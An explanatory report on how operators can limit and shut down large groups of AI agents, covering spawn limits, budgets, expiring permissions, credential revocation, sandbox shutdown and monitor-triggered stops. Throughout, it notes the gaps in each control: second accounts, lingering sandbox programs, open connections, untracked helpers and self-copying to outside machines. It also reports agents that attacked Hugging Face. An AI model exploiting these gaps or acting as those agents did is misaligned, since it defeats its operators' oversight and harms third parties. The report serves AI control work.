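If each agent may start 20 helpers, one level of helpers gives a group of 21 agents, two levels give 421, and three give 8,421. The operator can prevent this growth by setting one limit for the whole group. That limit has to cover the total number of agents started, not only the number running at once. An agent with access to a second account might still escape the limit.

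A shared budget runs out faster when there are more agents. At the $36 a day that a nonstop agent costs on Kimi, a budget of $100 lasts one agent almost three days, 1,000 agents four minutes and 10,000 agents 24 seconds. Giving each of 1,000 agents its own $100 budget would let them spend $100,000 in total. The meter also has to update often. If it updates every five minutes, 1,000 agents can overspend by $125 before it cuts them off. Budgets are a poor defence against damage that uses few tokens, since an agent can delete a database with a few dozen. When the money runs out, the model stops replying, but a program that an agent has already started may keep running in its sandbox.

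Expiring permissions stop working unless a person or program renews them. They are useful when the operator has lost track of an agent, because the agent loses its access without anyone having to find it. Shorter permissions give the agent less time to act before that happens. After something goes wrong, 1,000 agents could take up to 45,000 actions with hour-long permissions, compared with 750 with minute-long ones. With 30,000 agents, the renewal service would handle about eight requests a second for hour-long permissions and 500 a second for minute-long ones. If the renewal service broke down, agents doing legitimate work would also stop. Some services check a permission only when a connection opens, so an agent that is already connected may keep its access after the permission expires.

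Revoking a credential means cancelling a key, password or token before it expires. The agent loses access at its next request if the service checks each time that the credential is still valid. Giving each agent its own key lets the operator cut off some agents without stopping the rest. With 1,000 agents, though, the operator has to work out which keys to cancel and whether any agent has obtained others.

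Deciding to revoke credentials can take much longer than revoking them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked for credentials to be revoked after its internal investigation of the July incident. OpenAI learned that they had already been revoked, and that its own agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

Shutting down a whole group is the most complete of these measures. An agent needs a new reply from the model for every step, so the operator can halt the group by refusing its requests where they enter the service. Stopping one replica of the model isn't enough, because the scheduler may send the agents' requests to another, and stopping it would also interrupt other customers' work. After refusing the requests, the operator has to close the agents' sandboxes, where programs may still be running. Closing sandboxes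 can take longer than opening them. DeepSeek's platform could create 30,000 in about six seconds. Some of Amazon's tasks timed out when stop requests came in at 117 a second, and at that rate stopping 30,000 would take more than four minutes.

The order matters as well:

change in agents running = agents started − agents stopped

If an operator stops 50 agents a second while the rest start 100 new ones a second, the group grows, so the operator has to block new starts first. The operator also needs a record of which agent started which. Otherwise, it may stop the visible agents and leave their helpers running. Keeping this record is simpler than tracing each act to a principal.

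A monitor could remove the ten-minute delay by triggering the shutdown itself, but false alarms would then interrupt work. With one false alarm per 100,000 actions, a group of 1,000 agents would produce one about every two hours, so stopping the group at the first alarm would make long jobs almost impossible. If the rule required five alarms in the same hour, a mistaken shutdown would happen only about once in 13 months, assuming the alarms were independent. Mistaken shutdowns would be more frequent in practice, because copies of one agent often do the same harmless but suspicious-looking thing at the same time. The operator could respond to the first alarm with a milder step, such as blocking new starts, and keep the full shutdown for stronger evidence.

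It can be hard to tell afterwards what stopped a group of agents. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ended their runs early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. A stopped agent can start again if its context is still on a disk, so the operator has to prevent automatic restarts while keeping the transcripts for investigators. The operator also has to deal with unfinished work, because an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave some customers in both and some in neither.

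These measures all depend on controlling the model service, sandboxes or accounts that the agents use, so they would not stop an agent running on a computer outside the operator's control. The UK AI Security Institute has found that AI models have become much better at the steps involved in copying themselves to other machines in controlled tests.
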